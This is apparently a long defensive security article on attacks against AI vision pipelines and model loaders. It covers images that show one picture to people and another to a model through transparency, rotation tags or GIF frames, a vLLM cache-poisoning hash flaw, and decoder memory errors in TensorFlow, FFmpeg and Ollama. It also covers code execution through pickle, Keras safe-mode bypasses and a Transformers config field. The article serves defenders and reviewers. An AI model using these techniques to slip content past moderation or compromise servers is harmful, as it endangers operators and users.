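Xia and Chen also built a detector. It compares the brightness values of the image without alpha with those of the image blended onto each of 256 greys, and flags the file if fewer than 5% of the values overlap. It classified 1,000 attack images and 1,000 normal PNG files correctly. They don't report, however, how many of the normal files used transparency, and a fully opaque file passes automatically. Thin black line art on a transparent background might well cause false alarms.

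Video needs the opposite arrangement of light and dark, because most players use a black background. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore made the hidden video lighter than the visible one. In ten test videos of street scenes, the output of all five object detectors matched the hidden video better than the visible one. Open-VCLIP, a model that labels videos, ranked the hidden video's label first in only 71.6% of 6,660 cases, although they claim 100% success in all scenarios in the abstract. The model ranked the visible video's label first in 0.06% of cases, so the attack did reliably hide from it what people saw.

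Yi and colleagues recommend blending each frame onto black before detection. This isn't enough for every service, because YouTube's and Google Drive's players use grey and iPhone Photos uses white, according to their survey.

### Stored rotation

Many phones save an upright photograph as a sideways grid of pixels, with a tag in the file's EXIF data (information the camera adds) that specifies how to rotate it for display. OpenCV's usual reading function applies the tag by default. Pillow's doesn't, so the program also has to call `ImageOps.exif_transpose`.

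*Which Way Is Up?* (Shi and Gong, 2026) tested five models that work out camera positions and 3D structure from a set of photographs. The official loading code for four of them ignored the orientation tag. Turning three of twelve photographs sideways lowered the accuracy of the camera positions, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.36 for Depth Anything 3, the worst-affected model, and by 0.03 for the most robust. The models' confidence scores were a weak sign of the problem. Depth Anything 3 gave a sideways photograph a lower score than an upright one from the same set in 70% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

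Researchers have missed this problem. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) corrects an error in an earlier draft, whose code opened a photograph with Pillow and ignored its orientation tag. Google's Gemini turned the sideways picture upright, and the researchers mistook the resulting patterns for a property of Gemini. In *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a program measured the cloudiness of water from phone photographs, which Samsung and Huawei phones stored in different orientations. Matching the orientations reduced the average error on whole Huawei images from 7.0 to 6.5 turbidity units.

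None of these cases involved an attacker, but anyone can edit the tag. It can only rotate the image in quarter turns or mirror it, which limits the damage, but that is enough to turn a 6 into a 9 or to give a text filter upside-down writing.

Applying the orientation tag makes the model's picture match the viewer's, but doesn't guarantee that either is upright. In the original files of ETH3D, a collection of test photographs, the tags mark all 34 sideways pictures as upright. Turning a picture also changes its shape, which can cause problems in later steps. One model's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.66 after Shi and Gong corrected the rotation, because its loader stretched every photograph to the shape of the first. They recommend padding the pictures instead of stretching them.

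### Colour, animation and disagreeing decoders

A file's *colour mode* determines what its numbers stand for. In a palette image, each pixel stores a position in a table of colours, so the number 7 may mean dark red in one file and pale blue in another. Code that treats these positions as brightness produces a meaningless picture. Pillow's conversion to RGB looks up the palette correctly, but it doesn't apply a *colour profile*, an optional part of the file that specifies exactly which colours the numbers represent. Viewers that apply the profile usually show slightly different colours from those the model receives. A profile can also swap channels, so an object that looks red on screen would reach the model as green or blue.

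A browser plays every frame of an animated GIF, but Pillow opens only the first unless the program selects another. An attacker could put a harmless picture in the first frame and a forbidden one in the second, and a moderation model that checks only the first frame would approve the file. About half of the cloud services that Xia and Chen tested accepted GIF files. A service that can't check every frame should display only the frame it checked.

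Two decoders can also produce different pixels from the same file. Small differences are normal for JPEG, because decoders may round their calculations differently. Large differences come from bugs or from optional features that only one decoder supports. In the Maryland experiments described earlier, Google Photos displayed a face in a JPEG that OpenCV decoded incorrectly. Here too, a service can decode the upload once and use those pixels to make the copy that people see.

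### When one image gets another's stored result

Even when preprocessing is correct, the server can retrieve the wrong picture's data. To save time, vLLM stores its results for an image and reuses them when the same image arrives again. It identifies the image by a *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents. GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025) explains that vLLM calculated this code from the pixel bytes alone, without the width, height or colour mode (CVE-2025-46722).

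Consider 16 grey pixels stored in the order 0, 0, 255, 255, repeated four times. The same bytes form two different pictures:

```
2 wide, 8 high      4 wide, 4 high

  0   0               0   0 255 255
255 255               0   0 255 255
  0   0               0   0 255 255
255 255               0   0 255 255
  0   0
255 255
  0   0
255 255
```

One image has horizontal stripes, and the other is black on the left and white on the right. Their bytes are identical, so their hashes were too. If one user had sent the striped image, a later request with the other image could receive the stored result for the striped one. Two palette images with the same positions but different colours could collide in the same way, and so could videos.

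The advisory recommends that the hash include the image's dimensions, colour mode, format and other metadata, such as the palette. The flaw affected versions from 0.7.0 until the fix in 0.9.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* describes the attack as poisoning the cache and lists no suitable workaround, so operators have to upgrade. They should install at least 0.14.1, because the memory-address leak described at the start affected versions before that.

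The flaw has a CVSS score of 4.2, which is medium. To interfere with a particular picture, an attacker must first send the same bytes in another shape, which requires knowing the picture exactly. That is realistic for a public image or one the attacker supplied, but not for a private photograph. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation when the flaw became public.

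### Changing the picture before it becomes a file

A camera's sensor records raw data, which an image signal processor turns into an ordinary image by filling in missing colours, reducing noise and adjusting the tones. Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, altered the raw data so that the processor would produce an image-scaling attack.

Li and Chen's program has the same two aims as an ordinary image-scaling attack, but it has to work back through the processor to the raw data. If the processor's calculations are simple enough, the program can work out directly how each raw value affects the finished image. For other processors, they trained a neural network on pairs of raw and finished images to imitate the processor, then used the network to calculate the changes to the raw data.

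Li and Chen made 100 altered raw files for OpenISP, an open-source processor. After OpenCV shrank the resulting pictures with its nearest-neighbour or bicubic method, the classifier gave every one the target's label. To keep the attack hidden, they set a limit of 0.025 on the average change, but the bicubic versions exceeded it for two of the five targets. They didn't test whether people noticed the changes.

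The attack also fooled Baidu's animal classifier. However, Li and Chen assumed the applications they tested used OpenISP, and they didn't break into a phone or a car. A real attacker would need to supply raw files or tamper with the connection between sensor and processor. Median and averaging filters on the raw data reduced the success rate to zero, although the classifier still mislabelled some of the cleaned pictures. Since the attack depends on a resizer that skips pixels, an averaging resizer should stop it too.

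### Comparing the tensor with the screen

One test covers most of these cases: save the tensor the model receives, turn it back into an image and compare it with what the user was shown. The program should save the tensor immediately before the model's first operator, after all preprocessing. In PyTorch, a forward pre-hook, a function that runs just before a chosen part of the model, can do this. The following code then reverses the normalising step:

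```python
import numpy as np

def tensor_to_image(x, mean, std):
    # x is a NumPy array: channels x height x width
    mean = np.array(mean)[:, None, None]
    std = np.array(std)[:, None, None]
    pixels = (x * std + mean) * 255
    pixels = pixels.round().clip(0, 255).astype(np.uint8)
    return pixels.transpose(1, 2, 0)
```

With the constants from the first section, a red value of 1.31 becomes (1.31 × 0.229 + 0.485) × 255, or 200 again. Some vision-language models cut the picture into patches first, and the tester has to put the patches back in order.

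The other half of the comparison should be a screenshot from the browser or app that people use. Opening the file again with the same library would only repeat its mistakes. A small set of files exposes each fault:

| Test file | Sign of a fault in the recovered image |
|---|---|
| Black PNG at 10% opacity | black instead of light grey |
| Photograph with a rotation tag | sideways picture |
| Palette image | wrong colours or a meaningless pattern |
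| Picture with a channel-swapping profile | different colours from the screenshot |
| GIF with a number on each frame | only the number 1 |
| Ordinary JPEG | differences of more than a few brightness levels |

To automate the check, the tester can shrink the screenshot to the tensor's size with an averaging method and subtract one image from the other. The recovered image also shows whether preprocessing has cropped the edges, where an attacker could place content that people would see but the model would not.

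The cache flaw needs its own test, because the tensor can be correct while the server uses a stored result. A tester can send the bytes of one larger picture twice, with a different width and height the second time, and check that the second answer is the same whether the cache is empty or already holds the first picture's result. The two 16-pixel pictures won't work for this test if they have to be enlarged by repeating pixels, because that changes the order of their bytes.

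Outsiders can't save the tensor inside a closed service, but they can ask the model what it received. Xia and Chen suggest uploading a fully transparent image whose stored colour is red and asking what colour it is. An answer of "red" means the service discards transparency, while "white" or "black" means it blends the image onto that colour. Testers can also upload the numbered GIF and ask which numbers appear.

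## Memory errors in image decoders and tensor operators

In a memory error, native code reads or writes outside the memory it reserved, which can crash the server or give an attacker control of it. These errors often occur because the code uses the width and height in an image's header, or the dimensions a caller passes to an operator, without checking them.

### From a stated size to a memory error

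Suppose a decoder written in C stores sizes as 32-bit whole numbers, which can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. It receives a grey image with one byte per pixel, and the header gives the dimensions as 65,536 × 65,536.

1. The decoder reads the width and height. Each fits easily into 32 bits.
2. It multiplies them to find out how many bytes it needs. The correct answer is 4,294,967,296, one more than 32 bits can hold, so the result wraps round to 0, as a car's mileage counter does after its last number.
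3. It reserves 0 bytes. Many systems accept this request and return an address anyway.
4. It unpacks the first row and writes 65,536 bytes at that address, over whatever the program keeps there.

The wrapped multiplication is an *integer overflow*, and the write that runs past the reserved memory is a *buffer overflow*. Rejecting a result of zero doesn't solve the problem, because the computed size of a 65,537 × 65,537 pixel image wraps to 131,073 bytes, one byte less than the image's first two rows need.

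Python's own whole numbers grow as required and never wrap, but those in C and C++ have a fixed size. Using a larger type helps only if the program switches to it before multiplying. In this example, `width` and `height` are 32-bit numbers with the value 65,536:

```c
uint32_t a = width * height;            // 0
uint64_t b = width * height;            // still 0
uint64_t c = (uint64_t)width * height;  // 4,294,967,296
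```

The second line can overflow despite its larger variable, because the computer multiplies in 32 bits and only then copies the wrapped result into that variable. The third line gives the right size, but the program would now reserve 4.3 GB for a single picture, so it also needs an upper limit. The test `width > limit / height` applies one without risk of overflow, because division makes the number smaller. The code has to reject a height of zero first.

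### What each failure gives an attacker

Reads and writes outside reserved memory have different consequences. Bad sizes can also cause two related failures in which the program never leaves its own memory:

| Failure | What happens | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | the program uses data from beyond its reserved memory | secrets or memory addresses, or a crash |
| Out-of-bounds write | the program overwrites neighbouring data | a crash, altered results or remote code execution |
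| Failed assertion | a built-in check finds an impossible value and stops the program | denial of service |
| Memory exhaustion | the program reserves more memory than the machine can spare | denial of service, possibly for other programs too |

An out-of-bounds write is usually the most dangerous memory error because the neighbouring memory may contain the address of a function that the program will call later. An attacker who replaces that address can make the program run different code.

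The harm from an out-of-bounds read depends on where the data goes. In a resizer, a few stray bytes would become pixels in a small image that only the model receives, so a crash or a wrong answer is more likely than a leak. Other programs can leak much more. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models locally, that could let a malformed model file expose other users' conversations and passwords for other services.

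### Three flaws in TensorFlow's resizing code

Image resizers calculate sizes and positions from numbers that the caller supplies, so memory errors can arise in many places. TensorFlow's developers disclosed three such flaws in 2021. All three were fixed long ago, but they are typical of these errors.

CVE-2021-29537 affected `QuantizedResizeBilinear`, an operator that resizes *quantised* images, which store each value as a small whole number to save memory. Its `min` and `max` inputs specify the range those whole numbers represent. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-29537*, the code read each input as a single number without checking that it was one. The test case in GitLab's *CVE-2021-29537* (2021) passes an empty tensor for each, so the operator reads beyond the tensor's memory. The advisory's title calls this read a heap buffer overflow, a term that often suggests a write (the heap is the memory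 from which a running program reserves pieces).

The missing check is a single condition. In TensorFlow's C++ code, a check of this kind looks like this:

```cpp
OP_REQUIRES(context, min_tensor.NumElements() == 1,
            errors::InvalidArgument("min must be one number"));
```

If the condition is false, the operator returns an error to its caller and the program continues. The developers put the fix in TensorFlow 2.5.0 and planned to add it to four older series, in versions 2.4.2, 2.3.3, 2.2.3 and 2.1.4. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29537 (GCVE-0-2021-29537)*, an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's incident response centre, links to the patch, for anyone who maintains a private copy of the code.

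The same operator also had an arithmetic flaw. Bilinear resizing calculates a position between two pixels in the original image, then rounds it down and up to get those pixels' numbers. NVD's *CVE-2021-29529* explains that floating-point rounding could make one of these numbers wrong by one. For example, in a row of 10 pixels numbered 0 to 9, a position of 9.9999999 becomes exactly 10 when stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Rounding down then gives pixel 10, which doesn't exist. Checking the inputs wouldn't catch this, because the width and height are valid. The code has to limit both pixel numbers to the row's valid range after rounding.

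CVE-2021-41199 was an overflow in `tf.image.resize` caused by very large output sizes. The test case reprinted in Corgea's *Overflow/crash in `tf.image.resize` when size is large* enlarges five one-pixel images to about 1.6 billion pixels per side. The output would contain about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ numbers, which exceeds the signed 64-bit integer maximum of about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. Moving from 32 to 64 bits had raised the limit, but not enough to prevent this overflow.

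NVD's *CVE-2021-41199* records that a `CHECK` statement in TensorFlow detected the overflow in `tf.image.resize` and aborted the process. This protected the program's memory, but in a shared service it would also have ended every other user's request. A bad size should produce an error only for the caller who supplied it. MITRE's *Overflow/crash in `tf.image.resize` when size is large* lists affected versions up to but not including 2.4.4, 2.5.2 and 2.6.1, which contain the fix.

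An ordinary upload probably couldn't have triggered the flaws involving `min`, `max` or the output size, because in a photo service the developer's program normally chooses these values. The risk is higher in a service that lets users request an output size, or that runs models and operators supplied by its customers.

### The vLLM chain of February 2026

CVE-2026-22778, the vLLM flaw described at the start, combined a memory address leak with an out-of-bounds write in a video decoder. NVD published the entry on 2 February 2026.

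The address came from Pillow's error message for a file it couldn't identify as an image. The message included Python's description of the object that held the file's bytes, and that description contains the object's memory address. This is useful for debugging, but vLLM passed the message on to the client.

MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) gives the same reduction from 4 billion guesses to about 8. Since 4 billion is about 2³² and 8 is 2³, the error message supplied about 29 of the 32 bits an attacker would otherwise have to guess. A wrong guess typically crashes the process, so an attacker could practically make eight attempts but not billions.

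The out-of-bounds write came from the way video formats store colour. They often split a picture into a *luma* plane for brightness and two *chroma* planes for colour. People see fine detail mainly in brightness, so the chroma planes may have half the width and height of the luma plane. A JPEG 2000 image can include a table that identifies each plane.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), a copy of the full advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that the decoder followed this table even when it assigned the luma data to a chroma plane. For a picture of 150 × 64 pixels, the sizes are as follows:

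| Plane | Dimensions | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Luma data to be written | 150 × 64 | 9,600 |
| Memory reserved for chroma | 75 × 32 | 2,400 |
| Written past the end | | 7,200 |

The excess is always three quarters of the number of pixels, so a larger picture overwrites more memory. The decoder reserved memory for one arrangement of the planes and then used another without checking the size again. Every dimension in the file is valid, and no multiplication overflows.

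vLLM reached this decoder through OpenCV, which it used to read video, and OpenCV's package contained its own copy of FFmpeg 5.1. A default installation of vLLM required no authentication. Setting an API key (a password for programs) didn't prevent the attack either, because one route processed requests before checking the key.

#### What version 0.14.1 fixed

GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) describes two of the code changes behind vLLM 0.14.1. The changes added a function, `sanitize_message`, that removes memory addresses from error messages, and applied it at four places where vLLM handles errors. They fixed the leak but didn't change the decoder. OSV lists a third change without describing it.

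Removing the leak broke the chain because an attacker would again have to guess the address. But a malicious video could still crash a server that used the old decoder, so operators also needed to replace the decoder. OSV attributes the flaw to both the bundled FFmpeg and libopenjp2, a separate JPEG 2000 library, so it is sensible to check both. Updating the system-wide FFmpeg may not help, because OpenCV's Python package can include its own copy. `cv2.getBuildInformation()` lists the versions of the FFmpeg components that OpenCV uses.

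The fix for the leak was also incomplete. According to MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), an entry published in June, several parts of vLLM caught errors themselves and sent the error text to the client without passing it through the new function. These included an Anthropic-compatible API route and a connection for live speech recognition. The same kind of malformed image made the Anthropic route reveal a memory address again. The developers fixed this in version 0.23.1rc0, so 0.14.1 is no longer an adequate minimum version.

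The June flaw received a CVSS score of 5.3, compared with 9.8 in February. Both entries concern the same kind of leak, but the February score covers the whole chain rather than the leak alone. An operator who still had the vulnerable decoder in June should have treated the new flaw as more serious than a 5.3.

### More decoder flaws in 2026

In June 2026, the software security company JFrog disclosed another size mismatch in FFmpeg, CVE-2026-8461, which it named PixelSmash. The flaw is in the decoder for the MagicYUV video format, which divides each frame into horizontal slices and can have chroma planes half the height of the luma plane. FFmpeg halved the height of the whole frame when it reserved memory, but halved the height of each slice when it wrote the data.

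SC Media's *FFmpeg vulnerability ‘PixelSmash’ could enable RCE via video file* gives the example of a frame 32 rows high, for which FFmpeg reserves 16 chroma rows. If the file divides the frame into slices of 31 and 1 rows, the MagicYUV decoder halves each height and rounds up, to 16 and 1. It therefore writes 17 chroma rows, the last of them outside the reserved memory. The code could prevent this by checking each slice's position against the reserved height or by rejecting any slice of odd height except the last. FFmpeg 8.1.2 contains a fix, and users who don't need MagicYUV can also build FFmpeg without its decoder.

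JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) lists vLLM among the projects that inherited the flaw through FFmpeg. The company describes its attack as reliable remote code execution, but SC Media reports that the demonstration on Jellyfin, a media server, worked only with address randomisation switched off. Linux enables this protection by default. The researchers suggested that a separate address leak could overcome it but hadn't demonstrated this. The result is good evidence that a video can crash many programs, but weaker evidence that the flaw alone gives an attacker control of a normally configured server.

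The same kind of mistake appeared in Ghostscript, a program that displays PDF and PostScript files. According to SC Media's *Critical Ghostscript vulnerability allows remote code execution*, a JPEG 2000 image inside a PDF could cause an out-of-bounds write when the image's components had different resolutions. The maintainers fixed the bug in version 10.08.0 in September.

A recent Pillow flaw also involved Ghostscript, although it isn't a memory error. An EPS image is a PostScript program, so Pillow passes it to Ghostscript to draw. According to GitLab's *Pillow CVE-2026-112900* (2026), Pillow didn't sanitize the file's name first, so Ghostscript could interpret a specially chosen name as command options. This could lead to remote code execution, and the official CVE record lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.2. The flaw affects versions from 2.6.0 until the fix in 13.0.0, which the Pillow project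 released on 16 October 2026.

A service that gives uploads its own file names, or keeps them only in memory, is much less exposed to this flaw. In the Japanese version of the post, GitLab (2026) recommends generated names as a temporary measure, along with limiting Pillow to the formats a service needs and removing Ghostscript where EPS isn't needed. Bounds checking in Pillow would not have prevented this flaw, but a service that accepted only PNG and JPEG would never have called Ghostscript.

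### When a valid file uses up the memory

A valid image file can exhaust memory. Image formats compress repeated pixels efficiently, so an all-black PNG of 50,000 × 50,000 pixels can take up less than 10 MB on disk. Pillow uses four bytes for each RGB pixel in memory, so the decoded image needs 10 GB. Such a file is called a *decompression bomb*.

Pillow protects against these files with a setting called `Image.MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS`, which defaults to about 89 million pixels. Pillow gives a warning when an image exceeds this limit and refuses to open one with more than twice as many pixels. The setting is shared across a Python process, so a single line of code can weaken the protection for all code in that process that uses Pillow.

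This happened in vLLM's code for preparing images for Nemotron-VL, a family of vision-language models. Ferris (2026) reports in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that the code changed the setting globally when it started, which allowed requests to reserve memory without limit. The flaw, CVE-2026-116177 (CVSS score 7.5), lets someone without an account bring down the server and affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x.

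Ferris argues that the score understates the disruption because vLLM usually runs on expensive GPU machines, where a restart interrupts jobs that may be hard to resume. Version 0.25.0 contains the fix. Operators who can't upgrade can require authentication and restrict who may send images.

Other vLLM flaws from 2026 involve limits on file size and number of frames. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-37237* (2026) describes how versions up to 0.17.0 downloaded images and audio from user-supplied URLs with no maximum file size. *CVE-2026-5497* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes requests that presented thousands of JPEG frames as a video, all of which vLLM decoded into memory. A limit on pixels per image would not have prevented either attack, because the download happens before decoding and each frame can be small.

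A size limit doesn't protect the server's memory if the program reads the entire file before checking its size, so the program should stop reading as soon as it reaches the limit.

### Reviewing an application and its operators

A reviewer can begin with the function that opens uploaded images. It should accept only the formats the service needs, check the dimensions before decoding and return a fixed error message:

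```python
from PIL import Image

def open_upload(stream):
    try:
        image = Image.open(stream, formats=["PNG", "JPEG"])
        width, height = image.size
        if width * height <= 25_000_000:
            image.load()
            return image
    except Exception:
        pass  # record the details in a private log
    raise ValueError("The image could not be used")
```

`Image.open` reads the header and `image.load` unpacks the pixels, so the function rejects an oversized picture before reserving memory for it. The multiplication is safe because Python integers don't overflow. The limit of 25 million pixels allows the 4,000 × 3,000 photograph from the first section. At four bytes per pixel, each image can take up to 100 MB, and 100 simultaneous requests could use 10 GB. The service therefore also needs limits on simultaneous requests, downloaded bytes and video frames.

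Any library in the process can change Pillow's pixel limit, so the reviewer should print `Image.MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS` after all the models have loaded. Testing only the main route for leaks in error messages isn't enough, as the incomplete vLLM fix shows. The reviewer can send an invalid image through every route that accepts images, including streaming connections, and search the responses for memory addresses and file paths.

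These precautions can't correct a mistake inside a permitted decoder. Running the decoder in a separate process with a memory limit and few permissions reduces the damage, because the model keeps running if the decoder crashes, and an attacker who takes control of the decoder still has to escape from that process. However, copying the decoded pixels to the model's process takes time.

For native code, the review has to follow each size from the input to the memory it controls:

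- Find every multiplication that contributes to the size of a reservation, including the number of channels and the bytes per value. The code should check for overflow before multiplying.
- Check where numbers change type. A negative 32-bit number can become enormous when the program treats it as unsigned, and a large 64-bit number can lose its upper half when copied into 32 bits.
- Compare the code that reserves memory with the code that fills it. They should use the same calculation, or the writing code should check the reserved size again, especially for chroma planes.
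- Test each argument with an empty tensor, a tensor of the wrong shape and a dimension of zero.
- Make sure that invalid input returns an error to the caller and doesn't stop the whole process.

Empty tensors remain a source of serious flaws. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes one in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, that was published in November. The program's server for sharing work between machines could write outside a tensor's memory when the destination tensor had no elements. Such a tensor has no valid position to write to but can still have an address, so the code has to check both the address and the number of elements. The flaw affects builds from b11450 until the fix in b12658 and has a CVSS score of 9.3.

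Reviewers can read a small custom operator this closely, but not all of FFmpeg or TensorFlow. For large libraries, they depend on fuzzers to find many of these mistakes and on the maintainers to fix them.

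## Loading model files without running an attacker's code

A model file is another input that an outsider may control. Developers download models from public sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million, and some services accept models from their customers. An attacker can use a malicious model to attack the machine that loads it if the file format can contain code, if the model's configuration can specify code for the loader to fetch, or if the loader uses false sizes from the file without checking them.

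### How pickle and safetensors store a model

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. If a program saves the complex number 3 + 4i, the file contains roughly these steps:

1. Find the function `complex` in the module `builtins`.
2. Take 3.0 and 4.0 as its arguments.
3. Call the function and return the result.

The ordinary loader calls the functions named in the file without checking whether they are harmless. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands, and also include the instructions for a working model so that the victim notices nothing. A reviewer can print the instructions with Python's `pickletools.dis` without running them.

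Pickle lets a file call functions as it loads because the format has to save almost any Python object. A PyTorch file can therefore contain a whole model, with its layers and the connections between them. Even when a file holds only weights, loading it calls a function to rebuild each tensor.

Safetensors, Hugging Face's format for weights, stores only numbers and descriptions of them. The file begins with the length of a header, followed by the header itself and then the numbers. For a tensor of 2 × 3 values with 32 bits each, the header contains an entry like this:

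```json
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]}}
```

The entry gives the tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the data. The loader can check that these agree, since six values of four bytes each fill the 24 bytes exactly. Nothing in the header can make the loader call a function. However, the file doesn't describe how the layers fit together, so the program needs code for that from elsewhere. A user who copies this code from the same stranger who supplied the weights again risks running an attacker's code.

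*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats of five widely used frameworks. The table below summarises the main formats and adds safetensors and GGUF (a format for language models), which the comparison left out.

| Format or loading mode | Contents | How an attacker's code could run |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, PyTorch with `weights_only=False` | instructions for rebuilding any object | by design |
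| PyTorch with `weights_only=True` | pickled tensors and simple values | through a flaw in the restrictions |
| Keras `.keras` | a JSON description of the layers, and weights | through functions that the description names |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | a graph of operators, and weights | through operators that read files or use the network |
| ONNX | a graph of predefined operators, and weights | through added operator libraries or a flaw in the loader |
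| Safetensors, GGUF | tensors and settings | through a flaw in the loader |

### Restricted modes and their bypasses

PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting still reads pickle, but accepts only tensors and simple values and blocks all other imports. PyTorch's documentation presented this mode as safe. In the advisory for CVE-2025-32434, reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), the researcher Ji'an Zhou reported that a model file could run code despite the setting. The flaw affects versions up to 2.5.1 and is fixed in 2.6.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists a CVSS score of 9.3.

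The advisory doesn't explain how the bypass worked. Zhou later gave a talk on the dangers of TorchScript, PyTorch's system for saving models as programs, so the attack probably used TorchScript. In their 2026 work on run-time analysis, Digregorio and colleagues report that the malicious code ran when the model computed an answer. This fits the use of TorchScript, and means that a test that only loads the file would miss the attack. Digregorio and colleagues could carry out only part of one of their four attack scenarios with this flaw, so the flaw may give an attacker less direct control than the score suggests.

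For the 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues searched the code of Keras and Skops, two tools advertised as secure ways to load complete models. Skops saves models from the scikit-learn library. Both tools use JSON instead of pickle. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code.

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive containing a JSON list of layers, and Keras turns each name in the list into a Python object. A setting called `safe_mode`, on by default, blocks Lambda layers that contain saved Python code. Three of the flaws defeated it:

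- The list could name a function from any Python module as a layer, including one that starts other programs (CVE-2025-1550). Keras 3.9 restricted imports to trusted modules, mainly its own.
- A Lambda layer could still refer to functions inside Keras (CVE-2025-9906). The researchers used one of these to switch safe mode off, and another to load a model without it. The developers then blocked such functions and required every imported object to be of a type that Keras is meant to save.
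- With models in the older HDF5 format, Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` without a warning (CVE-2025-9905). Version 3.11.3 applies the setting to these files too.

Google's security team at first declined to fix the HDF5 flaw because it no longer considered safe mode a reliable security boundary. It told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." Keras's developers fixed it anyway. The history supports Google's judgement. The second flaw bypassed the fix for the first, and in 2026 Digregorio and colleagues reported another bypass, a layer that loads a separate SavedModel from outside the file. Each fix still removes an easy attack, so safe mode is worth leaving on.

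Skops lists unfamiliar types and asks the user to approve them before loading. In two flaws, it checked one part of a file entry but acted on another, so a user could approve a harmless integer type and loading the file would call something else. In the third, Skops's tool for writing model descriptions silently used a pickle-based library to load any model that wasn't a ZIP archive. Versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed these flaws.

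Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the file format alone doesn't make loading secure. JSON is only text, but a loader that calls functions named in the file, with arguments from the file, gives it much the same power as pickle. ONNX reduces this risk by limiting models to predefined operators, but many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it, and it is much less useful for further training.

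### A configuration field that downloaded code

Transformers is Hugging Face's library for downloading and running published models. Its `from_pretrained` function downloads the weights and a settings file, `config.json`. Some models also need their own Python code, which Transformers is supposed to run only if the user changes `trust_remote_code` from its default of `False` to `True`.

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by the firm that discovered CVE-2026-4372, describes how an attacker could run code with the default setting:

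1. Transformers copied almost every field in `config.json` into its internal settings, including fields meant only for its own use.
2. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the calculation that relates the words in a text to each other.
3. If the field contained an address of the form `owner/repository`, Transformers treated it as a package of GPU operators on Hugging Face.
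4. Transformers downloaded the package and imported it, which ran the attacker's Python code.

The developers had protected the public version of this field but not the internal one, and the code that fetched operators never checked `trust_remote_code`. The model then loaded normally, without a warning. Storing the weights in safetensors would not have prevented the attack, which didn't use the weights.

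The attack worked only if the victim had installed an optional package named `kernels`. According to Pluto Security, the flaw affects Transformers from 4.56.0 through the 5.2 series. MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected and doesn't mention the package. Pluto Security's account is more precise because it identifies the change that introduced the flaw. Security tools that rely on MITRE's record may therefore flag systems that were never vulnerable.

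Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions over roughly six months, but only about 1.7 million of `kernels`. Downloads aren't a count of machines, because automated systems often install the same package many times, but the figures suggest that most installations lacked `kernels`. The firm argues that installations with `kernels` were unusually valuable targets, because GPU servers often hold passwords for cloud services. MITRE's record gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.8 and includes a note from CISA, which knew of no exploitation as of May 2026.

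Version 5.3.0 ignores the dangerous field and a similar one in configuration files. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for operator packages from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones blocks only the dangers developers have thought of. The `trust_remote_code` requirement makes this weakness less serious, since an attacker who found another way to name a package would still need the user's consent.

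### A tensor larger than its file

GGUF files contain no instructions for the loader to carry out, but the Ollama flaw in the previous section shows that they can still be dangerous. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), Ollama used the tensor positions and sizes in the file's header without checking them. An attacker could upload a file with a very large stated size and very little data, then ask the server to quantise the model. While converting the numbers, Ollama read past the end of the data and saved what it read there as weights of the new model.

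For example, if the header specified a million 16-bit values and the file contained only ten, the server copied almost 2 MB of its own memory into the new model. The attacker could then use Ollama's normal publishing feature to send the model, with any conversations and passwords in it, to their own server. The upload, conversion and transfer each took one request, and none required a password.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes a very similar Ollama flaw, CVE-2026-5757. Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program when it reads past the end of an array. But the faulty code used `unsafe.Slice`, which accepts whatever length the program gives it.

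*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the security firm that found CVE-2026-7482, estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, but according to OSV it accepts only local ones unless the operator changes a setting. Operators should check how their server is set, since an outsider can't reach one that accepts only local connections.

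Version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw by comparing the number of values in each tensor with the size of the data. Cyera also recommends putting a login in front of the server and replacing any passwords that an exposed server held in memory, because upgrading can't undo an earlier leak.

### Scanners, labels and users' trust

Of the five model-sharing sites in the 2025 study, only Hugging Face documented that it scanned uploads. Digregorio and colleagues got permission to upload their attacks to test the scanners, along with ordinary Keras models for comparison. The flaws had been public for several weeks by then, and the researchers did not try to disguise the files.

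| Uploaded file | Harmful? | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, function named as a layer | yes | Unsafe |
| Keras, safe mode switched off | yes | none, because one scan never finished |
| Keras, HDF5 | yes | Unsafe |
| Skops, two approval flaws | yes | Safe, for both |
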